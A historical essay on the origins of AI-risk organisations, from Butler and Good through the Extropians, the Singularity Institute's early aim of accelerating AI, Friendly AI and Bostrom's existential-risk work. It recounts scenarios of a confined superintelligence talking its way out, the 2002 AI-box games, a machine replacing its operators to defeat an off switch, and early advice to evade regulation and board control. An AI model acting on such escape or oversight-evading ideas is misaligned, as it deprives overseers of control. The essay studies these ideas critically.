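# How organisations working on advanced AI risk began: their first aims and their ties to futurist movements

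## Which futurist movements came before the first AI risk organisations?

The first organisations devoted to the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) appeared in the United States and Britain between 2000 and 2016. Some of their founders already knew one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had argued about the future on a transhumanist mailing list in the late 1990s.

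Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and present levels of intelligence. The political theorists Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier trace it to British socialist scientists of the 1920s, chiefly J.B.S. Haldane and J.D. Bernal, who also favoured eugenics. Critics of AI risk research now emphasise that support for eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. In *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), Bell and Taillandier write that the movement's centre then shifted from Britain to the United States and its politics from socialism to liberalism. Extropianism, a largely libertarian form of transhumanism, began in California in the late 1980s around the philosopher Max More.

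Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. A superintelligence would far exceed the best human minds in almost every field. The Singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which believers expect the future to change in ways no one can predict. A Singularitarian wants the Singularity and works to bring it about. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

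### Warnings older than the movement

The fear of machines beyond human control is older than any of these terms. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch. Butler applied Darwin's theory to clocks and steam engines. He argued that people were breeding their own successors by giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", and would in time become the inferior race. People might still live comfortably, since machines would need them for food and repairs and would treat them as people treat horses and dogs. Butler nevertheless called, with mock solemnity, for the destruction of every machine, and concluded that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

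In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing, with Samuel Butler in mind, predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) includes Turing's remark in a timeline of such warnings. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, posted the timeline under the name lukeprog.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained how a machine that people built for their own ends could harm them, a question Butler and Turing had left vague. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with IBM's existing checkers programs, which learned from past games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener warned that such a machine may act too fast for its makers to see the danger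 in time to switch it off. It also pursues the goal they gave it, even if they meant something else. He imagined a bottle factory, set to maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles, and a military machine that learns from war games and wins on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". Researchers now call this problem alignment, and Wiener thought a machine could pose it without being cleverer than people.

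I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, added the idea that later founders built on most. The argument in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) runs as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
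3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Its successors could do the same again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

Good's conclusion came with the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The argument depends mostly on step 4. Better designers produce better designs, but an explosion follows only if their ability grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding the next improvement. Otherwise, progress slows down. Good thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

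Good voiced both hope and fear about ultraintelligent machines. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. In 1959 he had written that the intelligence explosion might end in utopia or in extermination, and that the important thing was to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". In a 1970 passage that Muehlhauser reprints, he explained that an off switch would not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He wanted the safeguards thoroughly discussed by 1980 and proposed that somebody start an association to consider them. The Singularity Institute opened thirty years after that proposal.

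### Vinge's Singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, brought these ideas to the futurists. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first printed piece on the Singularity to *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The influential version was *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored. In it he forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers that "wake up", from large networks together with their users, from very close links between people and computers, or from biological improvement of the brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware, and he based the date mainly on the steady growth of computing power.

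Vinge held that if the singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation brings economic, military and even artistic advantage, so a law forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This is a good reason to doubt that a ban by one country would work. But Vinge also claimed that governments could not stop it even if all of them understood and feared the threat, and his only argument for this much stronger claim was competitive advantage.

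Vinge argued that confining the machine would also fail. He compared it to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. He thought building rules into the machine was no better, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able, and competitors would prefer the more dangerous version. He considered human extinction one possible result, and perhaps not the most frightening.

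The paper acknowledged that the Singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most experts supposed, the hardware of 1993 might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude, and progress might level off before any machine woke up. Otherwise, the paper argued, people could only set the initial conditions. Readers who accepted this argument could try to steer the Singularity or hasten it, and Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* soon proposed hastening it.

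### Where the later founders met

The oldest of the meeting places was the Foresight Institute, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in California in 1986 to prepare society for nanotechnology, the building of materials and machines atom by atom. Drexler's book of the same year, *Engines of Creation*, promised abundance but also warned of self-copying machines that might spread out of control. Drexler wanted safeguards developed along with the technology. Vinge credits him with a similar view of AI, that superhuman intelligences were near and threatening, but that people could confine them with rules or walls and use their results safely.

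More and Tom W. Bell, students at the University of Southern California, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. The Extropy Institute grew out of it. Bell and Taillandier mention the institute's founding together with the magazine's, while the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* dates the institute to 1990 and its email list to 1991. "Extropy" was coined to mean the opposite of entropy, and More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined it as a measure of qualities such as intelligence, energy, diversity and growth. Members sought to use technology to overcome the limits on "life, liberty, and boundless achievement", in the words of More's *Extropy Institute information*. A reporter for *The Observer* (1995) visited a gathering in a Culver City apartment and found a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. They spoke of growth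 and of escape, above all from death and the state.

The institute's email list had a more lasting influence than most of its other work. Muehlhauser says that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel later developed in public many ideas first raised on the list. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so outsiders cannot easily check who proposed what in the first half of the 1990s.

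Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 with the philosopher David Pearce and other transhumanists. They wanted academic respectability and room for politics other than libertarianism. Bell and Taillandier cite a 1999 text by Bostrom and others on "species-destroying scenarios", in which future AI or nanotechnology, unlike a war or a natural disaster, would leave nobody the chance to learn from mistakes. The association renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008.

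Yudkowsky had lost patience with the Extropians list. His announcement *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999) repeated three complaints about it: too little discussion of what to do now, no members with the resources to do anything, and too many poor posts. Members of the new list were to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". Yudkowsky vetted applicants but promised to relax the standards for "any random millionaire" who showed an interest. The rules allowed only brief mentions of ethics and barred discussion of whether a given future was desirable in principle.

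The SL4 list followed in 2000. Its name stood for "shock level four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how strange a future a person could contemplate calmly. Its members discussed ways to speed up the Singularity, but also existential risks and Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for humanity. In doing so, they reopened the question that the 1999 rules had excluded.

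### The Extropians debate Vinge, September 1998

A two-week debate on the Extropians list is a fair example of these discussions. Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, tried to keep the debate to Vinge's own concept of the singularity and passed on Vinge's replies. Hanson doubted that faster processors must mean faster progress. He argued that growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster in the past century without much effect on growth. Hal Finney, a programmer, answered that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total thinking power to matter, and that they would dominate it within a few decades. Hanson replied that, even so, the present trend would give a doubling about every two years, which might be too slow for what Vinge described.

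Yudkowsky, who had just turned nineteen, had written a simple model of the explosion. Suppose that engineers take two years to double the speed of computers. Once computers as able as people do the engineering, each doubling of their speed halves the time to the next one, and the waiting times add up to

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which computing power would be infinite. Hanson objected that hardware had never behaved like this. The human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in doubling times, and nobody expected that hiring twice as many hardware researchers would halve them. This is the weak point in step 4 of Good's argument, now with some history behind it. Yudkowsky replied that the model was only an illustration of positive feedback, since it left out nanotechnology and gains in the quality of thought. He then made a bolder claim: given a Manhattan Project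 and computing power equal to a human brain, he could build a transhuman intelligence within five years, and the Singularity would come between an hour and a year later.

Vinge thought the most likely outcome was a "very hard takeoff", meaning a sudden jump to superhuman intelligence. The second most likely, in his view, was no Singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of software. Hanson gave up trying to work out what Vinge meant, complaining that he seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The main contributors disagreed about how fast the change would be and whether people could understand what came after. There was little discussion of how to make a superhuman mind safe, except in a parody by Mitchell Porter, who flipped a coin and reported that a superintelligence would not raise humans to its own level and might or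 might not leave them alone.

### Libertarians and social democrats

The movement's politics shaped what its members could propose to do about a danger. Max More drew on Nietzsche, Hayek and Ayn Rand and rejected even libertarian parties as too political. Some extropians would have kept a minimal state, but according to Bell and Taillandier, most wanted private contracts to replace police, money and national defence. Such a scheme had no place for public regulation of a dangerous technology. Tom W. Bell sketched a community called Extropia that would settle on the open sea, beyond any government's reach.

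James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, attacked transhumanist libertarianism from the left. In *Why democratic transhumanism*, posted to the Extropians list, Hughes (2001) argued that liberals and social democrats share with transhumanists the aim of developing human capabilities to the full, with liberty, equality and solidarity as means to it. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2002) traced the movement to "white, male, affluent, American Internet culture" and its usual militant libertarianism. He advised transhumanists to take part in politics and to embrace government action on the fairness, safety and effectiveness of new technologies, arguing that this would win them a larger and broader audience. He was writing about enhancement technologies in general and did not propose a policy on superintelligence.

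Anders Sandberg (2002) replied on the list that the essay was important, but declined to endorse its conclusions. Another subscriber asked whether the World Transhumanist Association, which also upheld a moral right to transform oneself, was bringing libertarianism in "through the back door". In 2004 Hughes and Bostrom founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies to promote a liberal democratic transhumanism. Meanwhile, in his papers on existential risk, Bostrom called on states to coordinate against dangers that markets gave little incentive to prevent.

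### The organisations in order of founding

| Year | Organisation | Place | Founders | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Foresight Institute | California | K. Eric Drexler, Christine Peterson | Prepare society for nanotechnology |
| 1990 | Extropy Institute | California | Max More, Tom W. Bell | Use technology to overcome human limits |
| 1998 | World Transhumanist Association | International, online | Nick Bostrom, David Pearce | Make transhumanism academically respectable and politically broad |
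| 2000 | Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (MIRI from 2013) | Atlanta | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins | Build a self-improving AI and bring about the Singularity |
| 2004 | Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies | Connecticut | Nick Bostrom, James Hughes | Promote a liberal democratic transhumanism |
| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford | Nick Bostrom | Study large questions about humanity's future |
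| 2010 | DeepMind | London | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | "Solve intelligence" |
| 2012 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Cambridge, England | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | Study and reduce risks of human extinction |
| 2014 | Future of Life Institute | Boston area | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others | Support work that safeguards life |
| 2015 | OpenAI | San Francisco | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Advance AI to benefit humanity as a whole |
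| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | Berkeley | Stuart Russell | Turn AI research towards provably beneficial systems |

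## Why was the Singularity Institute founded to speed up AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) on 27 July 2000, a date given in the online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky, then twenty, had argued in writing for such an institute. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur who knew him from the Extropians list, paid its first costs. The organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants AI development to stop, but in the history on its website it describes the founders' goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI".

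Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build AI because he feared that nanotechnology could cause human extinction, and he looked to AI for protection.

### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, described how to get from the world of 2000 to a mind greater than human, and proposed an institute to do the work. He told the Extropians about it on New Year's Day, in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*. He called his method "navigation". A navigator lists the possible futures and picks the action that makes the better ones more likely. In symbols, the value of an action A is

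V(A) = Σ P(F given A) × V(F),

summed over every possible future F. His example compares two actions. A bold one leads to a nanotechnological war with a probability of 30% and to the Singularity with 50%, and a cautious one leads to them with 20% and 45%. Suppose that the Singularity is worth S, the war costs N, and every other future counts as zero. The cautious action is better if 0.10N is greater than 0.05S, which means if the war is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good. Yudkowsky admitted that he never did such sums and relied on rough rules drawn from them. The leading rule was not to lose permanently.

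He then estimated when each technology would arrive if progress went on at its current rate and nobody intervened.

| Technology | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010, perhaps earlier |
| Artificial intelligence | 2020 |
| Direct links between brains and computers | 2020 |
| Contributions from people whose brains were modified in childhood | 2030 |
| Uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) | 2040 |

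He had started from Drexler's forecast that nanotechnology would arrive in 2015, and moved the date earlier as he read about new laboratory results and investments. He expected powerful organisations to turn it into weapons immediately and use them for blackmail or attack. He argued that nanoweapons would lack the built-in limits of nuclear weapons that had helped prevent nuclear war. He thought most people would probably die, and perhaps all life in the Solar System. He also believed that trying to suppress a technology only does more damage.

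The only remaining solution was a mind powerful enough to stop such a war. By his estimates, AI was ten years behind nanotechnology, but money and programmers could speed it up far more easily than they could speed up uploading. He therefore aimed for a superintelligence by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

Much of this depended on guesses about nanotechnology. Yudkowsky admitted he found the descent into chaos hard to picture and could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through. The self-copying machines he feared had not appeared by his deadline.

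Yudkowsky's calculation also left out the possibility that a superintelligence would itself destroy humanity, because it divided the future mainly into destruction by weapons and rescue by better minds. He wrote that people could not afford to "be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". If a fraction q of Singularities would end as badly as the war, replacing a certain war with a Singularity is still a gain for any q below one. But replacing a future in which people survive without a superintelligence is a loss once q exceeds S/(S + N), where S is the benefit of a good Singularity and N is the harm of extinction. That threshold is one half if S and N are equal, and about 9% if N is ten times S. The case for haste therefore depended on war being nearly certain or superintelligence being nearly harmless, and in early 2000 Yudkowsky believed both.

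### From a programming language to a seed AI

A seed AI is an AI built to improve its own design repeatedly until it exceeds human intelligence. It can start out much less capable than a person, provided it is good at redesigning itself. Yudkowsky had published a first design, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, in 1998. In May 2000 he announced a new version to the Extropians in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived."

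Yudkowsky took as his model Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had achieved original results in games and computer chip design. He wanted to build a mind from modules, each for one subject. A module would represent things in its subject, notice simple facts about them, understand how they serve a purpose, and invent new designs. The most important module would deal with computer code. People have a visual cortex but no "codic cortex", so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter who works one dot at a time. An AI with a feel for code could improve other programs and eventually its own code.

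*The Plan to Singularity* laid out a sequence of products leading to this AI:

1. Flare, a programming language that would store programs, their data and their running state in XML, a common text format. XML is easy to label and extend, so programs could attach notes to any part of another program and act on them.
2. Aicore, a free AI framework that companies would use to write and repair software more cheaply. Its users would supply volunteers and money, as had happened with the Linux operating system.
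3. A compiler that could translate any program into Flare and back into fast machine code. An AI with this compiler could read and optimise all of its own code.
4. Elisson, the seed AI itself. Its makers would explain every part of the design to it, along with the reasons, and give it the goal of thinking better.

The institute would then quietly rent a supercomputer and run Elisson. Yudkowsky expected the AI's abilities to jump sharply near the human level. He assumed that progress would reinforce itself, which Hanson had questioned in 1998, and he still had no measurements to support this. He wrote that he could "hope and pray" the AI would not stop at human level.

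Within days or weeks, the AI would develop full nanotechnology in a small laboratory in the institute's basement. Tiny machines would spread unnoticed around the world until they could disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. The AI would reveal itself only after that, and people would no longer die.

Yudkowsky estimated that starting would cost about $100,000, with $300,000 available to support two developers for three years. Reaching the Singularity before the weapons arrived might take between $100 million and $1 billion. He hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would adopt the cause. He did not want to lead the institute himself because he thought he lacked a founder's personality.

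SIAI dropped most of this scheme almost at once. In a note that the *Timeline* dates to 1 September 2000, Yudkowsky declared much of the plan obsolete. A private team would now build the seed AI in three stages, without an AI industry or open source code. The plan is therefore good evidence of why the founders wanted an institute, but not of what the institute did. SIAI kept Flare, formally began developing it in July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin, and cancelled it in 2003.

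### Keeping politicians and directors out

Yudkowsky's conditions for the easiest and safest path included rich supporters in Silicon Valley, programmers who believed in seed AI, "no interference from politicians", and opponents of technology who were busy worrying about something else. He doubted that these conditions would last, because he expected others to spread the idea of the Singularity even if its supporters kept quiet.

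He therefore told supporters to prepare to fight regulation of AI, or to "evade those regulations if they are successful". He advised them to keep copies of their work in several countries, so that the project could move to Australia or even China. If AI were banned completely, programmers could work anonymously and send in their code encrypted. He thought such a ban unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue, and expected milder measures such as disclosure rules or limits on public funding. In practice, SIAI became an ordinary American charity, with tax exemption from 2001.

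Yudkowsky also distrusted the institute's own board. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the seed AI is ready to run and the directors lose their nerve, or demand unworkable rules like the ones in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbid robots to harm people. He wanted whoever understood the AI best to decide its goals, as an engineering question. If Singularitarians could vote on the goals, he argued, there was no reason to exclude the government. He proposed to publish the institute's accounts and to let staff leave with the code, so that engineers could escape a board that interfered. These measures gave nobody else any protection from the engineers. Yudkowsky accepted that the engineers might make mistakes but thought political control would be worse.

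He also advised supporters not to lie in their publicity, and to write so that a reader who later learned the whole story would not feel deceived. But he advised them to leave the most alarming parts out of introductory articles, including the prospect of an AI that rebuilds the Solar System.

### Why he expected a superintelligence to be good

In September 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of blog posts about how he had changed his mind. He wrote them five years or more after most of the events, and he treats his younger self harshly in them. He also wrote that he could not bear to reread his old work and was unsure of the order of events, so his account has to be checked against documents from the time.

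His earliest reason was an intuition. He had worked out his own ethics by thinking, so he supposed that a greater intelligence would have better ethics, as he recalls in a post on Read the Sequences, a website that reprints the series. By 1997 he had made this into an argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). Let p be the probability that life has a meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero. The expected gain from building a superintelligence is then

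p × (value of building − value of not building) + (1 − p) × 0.

The argument was that people could ignore the chance that life is meaningless, since nothing they did would then matter, and act as if it has a meaning. After thousands of years they still disagreed about what that meaning is, so they needed a superintelligence to find out. The reply to anyone who objected that the machine might kill everyone was that they had to believe either that killing everyone was right or that nothing was right, in which case building the machine was not wrong either.

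The algebra is correct, but the argument assumes that any mind that discovers what is right will feel bound to do it. It also assumes that if the universe has no built-in purpose, people's wish to stay alive doesn't matter. Yudkowsky later identified the first assumption as a confusion between what is right and what would compel every possible mind to act.

The other assumption troubled Yudkowsky first. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he recalls thinking in 2000 that some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute, was probably one of them. Yudkowsky felt he owed Atkins an honest project, so he began to work out a fallback morality that programmers could put into an AI.

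According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), this remained a contingency plan in 2001. Yudkowsky still wanted to start coding as soon as SIAI had the money, and repeated his old arguments against government control of technology. In the same post, he writes that he had earlier treated any movement towards superintelligence as good, with no hint of danger.

Documents from the time support most of this account but differ from it on two points. *The Plan to Singularity* already called for a safe goal system in later versions of Aicore, and warned that AI in every computer could be nearly as bad as nanotechnology, so Yudkowsky had seen some danger in AI before he doubted its morality. In the 2008 post, he also says that one thing he did change in 2001, once he saw that AI could be dangerous, was to drop the open-source scheme. But his note on the plan says that SIAI had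 abandoned the scheme largely because he now understood seed AI better and thought a small team could build it.

### Creating Friendly AI

SIAI published its first long work on safety, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), in June 2001, after a draft in April. Yudkowsky defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, once it can make plans and act on them in the world. He ruled out any design that depends on the AI staying stupid or believing something false, since such a design would fail as the AI improved. He also advised designers to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

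In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky tested whether people could keep an AI confined. He twice played the AI in conversation with a volunteer gatekeeper, and both volunteers let him out. The two games show that a person can persuade a gatekeeper, but they don't measure what an AI could do.

Yudkowsky argued that a list of fixed commands would not produce Friendliness, because the right action depends on facts that the programmers may not know. He imagined a country where two political parties both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side of the road is safer to drive on. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and direct cars to it, whatever its programmers believed.

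To make this possible, the AI would treat its programmers' statements about its goals as evidence, much as a scientist treats measurements. It would always be somewhat uncertain about what Friendliness is, so it could treat an instruction that conflicted with the rest of the evidence as a possible mistake to correct. Yudkowsky called this "external reference semantics". Under a further scheme, "causal validity semantics", the AI would also examine its own construction for errors that its makers had built in. It would therefore have reason to welcome correction, which an AI with fixed goals would have reason to resist.

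The main difficulty is that the AI can correct its programmers' mistakes only if it already has a good sense of what they meant and of what people in general would accept, which is most of what the programmers were trying to give it. Yudkowsky discussed a sceptic's example in which an AI told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, turns the whole Solar System into computers and kills everyone. He replied that the example shocks people because they all recognise the result as unfriendly, and that an AI with the same understanding might recognise it too. But this reply depends on whether such an AI can be built. An AI could also understand that people would object and have no motive to care.

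The book carried praise from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and from Drexler, then chairman of the Foresight Institute. Its view of government differed little from the plan's. In the policy chapter, Yudkowsky marked both regulation and relinquishment (a general agreement not to develop the technology) with a minus sign.

### The end of the old belief

Yudkowsky describes the final break in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008). He was writing a science-fiction story about a device that forces a chosen outcome by physical means, without thinking or wanting anything. He realised that the device, natural selection and human intelligence all push the future into a small part of what is possible. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

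An AI that maximises a utility function uses a model to predict the results of its possible actions, scores each result with that function, and takes the action with the highest score. If someone replaces the utility function but keeps the model, the AI is equally capable but pursues a different goal. Nothing in how it works makes it prefer results that people would call good. Yudkowsky concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for no purpose, by turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

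In a comment on the post, a reader called Roko objected that not every mind works this way, and that nobody had shown that minds which modify themselves end up doing so. Roko also saw a danger in squeezing human values into a formula just because it is simple. Yudkowsky agreed that people do not maximise a utility function, but stood by the insight. A modest version of it was enough for his break with the old belief, because if even one design for a superintelligence can pursue a goal that is fatal to people, intelligence does not guarantee good conduct. The post leaves open how likely such a design is.

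In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls that he had to stop, admit "I'm not ready", and accept that he did not yet know how to build such a machine. From then on, he intended to solve the problem of Friendliness before anyone at SIAI wrote an AI.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued against solving Friendliness before building AI in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that people who study Friendliness without a concrete AI design will miss important things. He also expected Friendliness to take longer to solve than the first powerful AI would take to build, so a group that waited for a solution would probably lose the race and have no effect on the result. He preferred to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, even if it was only somewhat safer than its rivals.

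Yudkowsky answered that safety cannot be added to a finished AI, because "Do the right thing" is the whole design. He also said that researchers have to forget their rivals and the time pressure before they can see what solving the problem requires. Legg's advice is better if a nearly right design is nearly as safe as an exactly right one. But Yudkowsky thought that small errors in a superintelligence's goals would be fatal, in which case being first with a partial solution gains nothing.

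### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would need to know what to do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky proposed that it should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The paper appeared around May 2004, at first under the name "Collective Volition".

His simplest illustration has two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. A person who wants the diamond asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense the person wants box A, but in a deeper sense they want box B. He calls this deeper wish "extrapolated volition". The AI would estimate it for all of humanity and act where the results agree, or "cohere". It would hold back where they conflict or where the estimate is too uncertain. The programmers would not have to settle moral questions themselves, and future generations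 would not have to live with the moral errors of 2004.

In 2008, Yudkowsky was still sending readers to the paper when they asked what a Friendly AI does, and they found several problems in it. One reader asked how the AI should weigh the wishes of people who love technology against those of people who hate it, and who will count as "humanity" in a future with new kinds of beings. Another replied that such disagreements come from differences in culture, and that better information and fuller argument would probably remove most of them. Nobody can check this in advance. If it is false, either the AI will find little agreement and do little, or its designers will have to choose a rule for settling conflicts, which is the kind of choice the scheme was meant to spare them.

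The proposal also needs a superintelligence to carry it out, because nothing else could predict what billions of people would want under conditions that none of them has experienced. The AI must therefore aim reliably at what people would want before it has worked out what that is, and the paper gives no method for writing that aim in code. One commenter asked for at least a formal definition of "Friendly", but none existed in 2008, four years after the paper.

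### When did SIAI turn to safety?

Published accounts disagree about when the institute turned its focus to risk. MIRI dates the turn to between 2000 and 2003. In *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky and Ruby place Yudkowsky's change of mind in roughly the same years, with the last step in 2003. A copy of Wikipedia's article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the focus on risk to 2005. But according to the *Timeline*, SIAI's tax filings for 2000 to 2006 listed its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", which suggests that safety was part of the aim from the start.

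The filings are limited evidence about the founding because American charities submit them after the end of the year they cover. The one for 2000 probably dates from 2001, when Yudkowsky was writing or had just finished *Creating Friendly AI*, so it does not show that the founders spoke of a Friendly AI in July 2000.

The date of 2005 is harder to explain, because SIAI had already been publishing on safety for four years. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to California, and that year it gave talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford University and elsewhere. That may be when outsiders first heard about the risks from SIAI.

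Most of the remaining disagreement comes from treating three changes as one, though they happened at different times. Yudkowsky came to doubt that a superintelligence would be moral, SIAI put safe design ahead of speed, and SIAI eventually gave up on building an AI and studied the problem instead.

Yudkowsky began to doubt his view of machine morality in 2000, with the thought about Atkins, and had fully abandoned it by 2002 or 2003. A reader who remembered the period commented under *My Naturalistic Awakening* that most of the change happened about a year earlier than Yudkowsky said, and recalled intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* appeared. The book partly supports this reader. Yudkowsky wrote in it in 2001 that the future of humanity was at stake in Friendly AI, which suggests that he already saw it as more than a contingency plan.

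Safe design had become a main subject of SIAI's research by April 2001, but the institute kept trying to build AI quickly for about two more years. It started work on Flare a month after it published *Creating Friendly AI*. In late 2002 or 2003, Yudkowsky decided that he was not ready to build an AI, and SIAI cancelled Flare in 2003.

The aim of building an AI outlasted both of these changes. When SIAI obtained tax exemption in 2001, it announced that it was analysing Friendly AI and promoting the idea to other AI projects, and that its long-term purpose was to bring about the Singularity directly. The Foresight Institute carried the announcement in its notice *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. The purpose stated on SIAI's tax filings began with the word "Create" until 2006 and changed in 2007. As late as 2008, Legg understood Yudkowsky's strategy as solving Friendliness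 and then building a powerful AI. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) described the organisation as a leader since 2000 in "studying the impact" of advanced AI, although its founders had set out in 2000 to build one.

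## How did Oxford come to house an institute on existential risk?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford in 2005 because Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist philosopher on a postdoctoral fellowship there, found a donor who shared his interest in the long-term future. Bostrom had already made the case for studying existential risk in two papers, the first of which appeared in a transhumanist journal he had helped found. In its first years FHI worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement, and AI became a main subject only from about 2011.

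### A transhumanist journal changes its name

Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998 and started *The Journal of Transhumanism* at the same time. Bostrom recalls in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) that they hoped the association would free the movement of the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier groups. The journal was later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, and its list of contents begins with articles by the roboticist Hans Moravec on when computers would match the human brain and by Robin Hanson on whether a singularity was near. Hanson became chief editor in autumn 1998. In *Seeking reviewers for J. of Transhumanism* (Hanson, 1998), he asked for expert reviewers and hoped the journal would earn a reputation for academic quality.

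Mark Walker, then the journal's editor, announced its new name on 19 July 2001 in *Journal of Evolution and Technology* (Walker, 2001). Four days later, in *Re: Journal of Evolution and Technology*, he wrote that "PR considerations" had motivated the change and that the name was one of Bostrom's suggestions. The Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History* wrongly dates the change to November 2004, when the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies took the journal over.

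Bostrom's paper on existential risk came out in March 2002, according to Oxford's record. By then, the peer-reviewed journal it appeared in no longer mentioned transhumanism in its title, although the World Transhumanist Association still published the journal.

### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom wrote the paper while teaching at Yale. He had presented an early version at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001, and he suggested in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* that the institute might turn it into a white paper. He thanked Hanson and Brian Atkins, the Singularity Institute's first funder, for comments, and cited Yudkowsky's draft on Friendly AI.

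*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. An existential risk affects everyone and allows no recovery. It threatens to wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ten years of a Nazi-style empire would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom gives existential risks their own category because, as he and others had written in 1999, they leave no chance to learn from mistakes. He also argues that markets provide too little protection against them, since everyone benefits from that protection whether or not they pay.

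He divided existential disasters into four classes:

- In a bang, intelligent life dies out suddenly, through accident or deliberate destruction.
- In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity.
- In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value.

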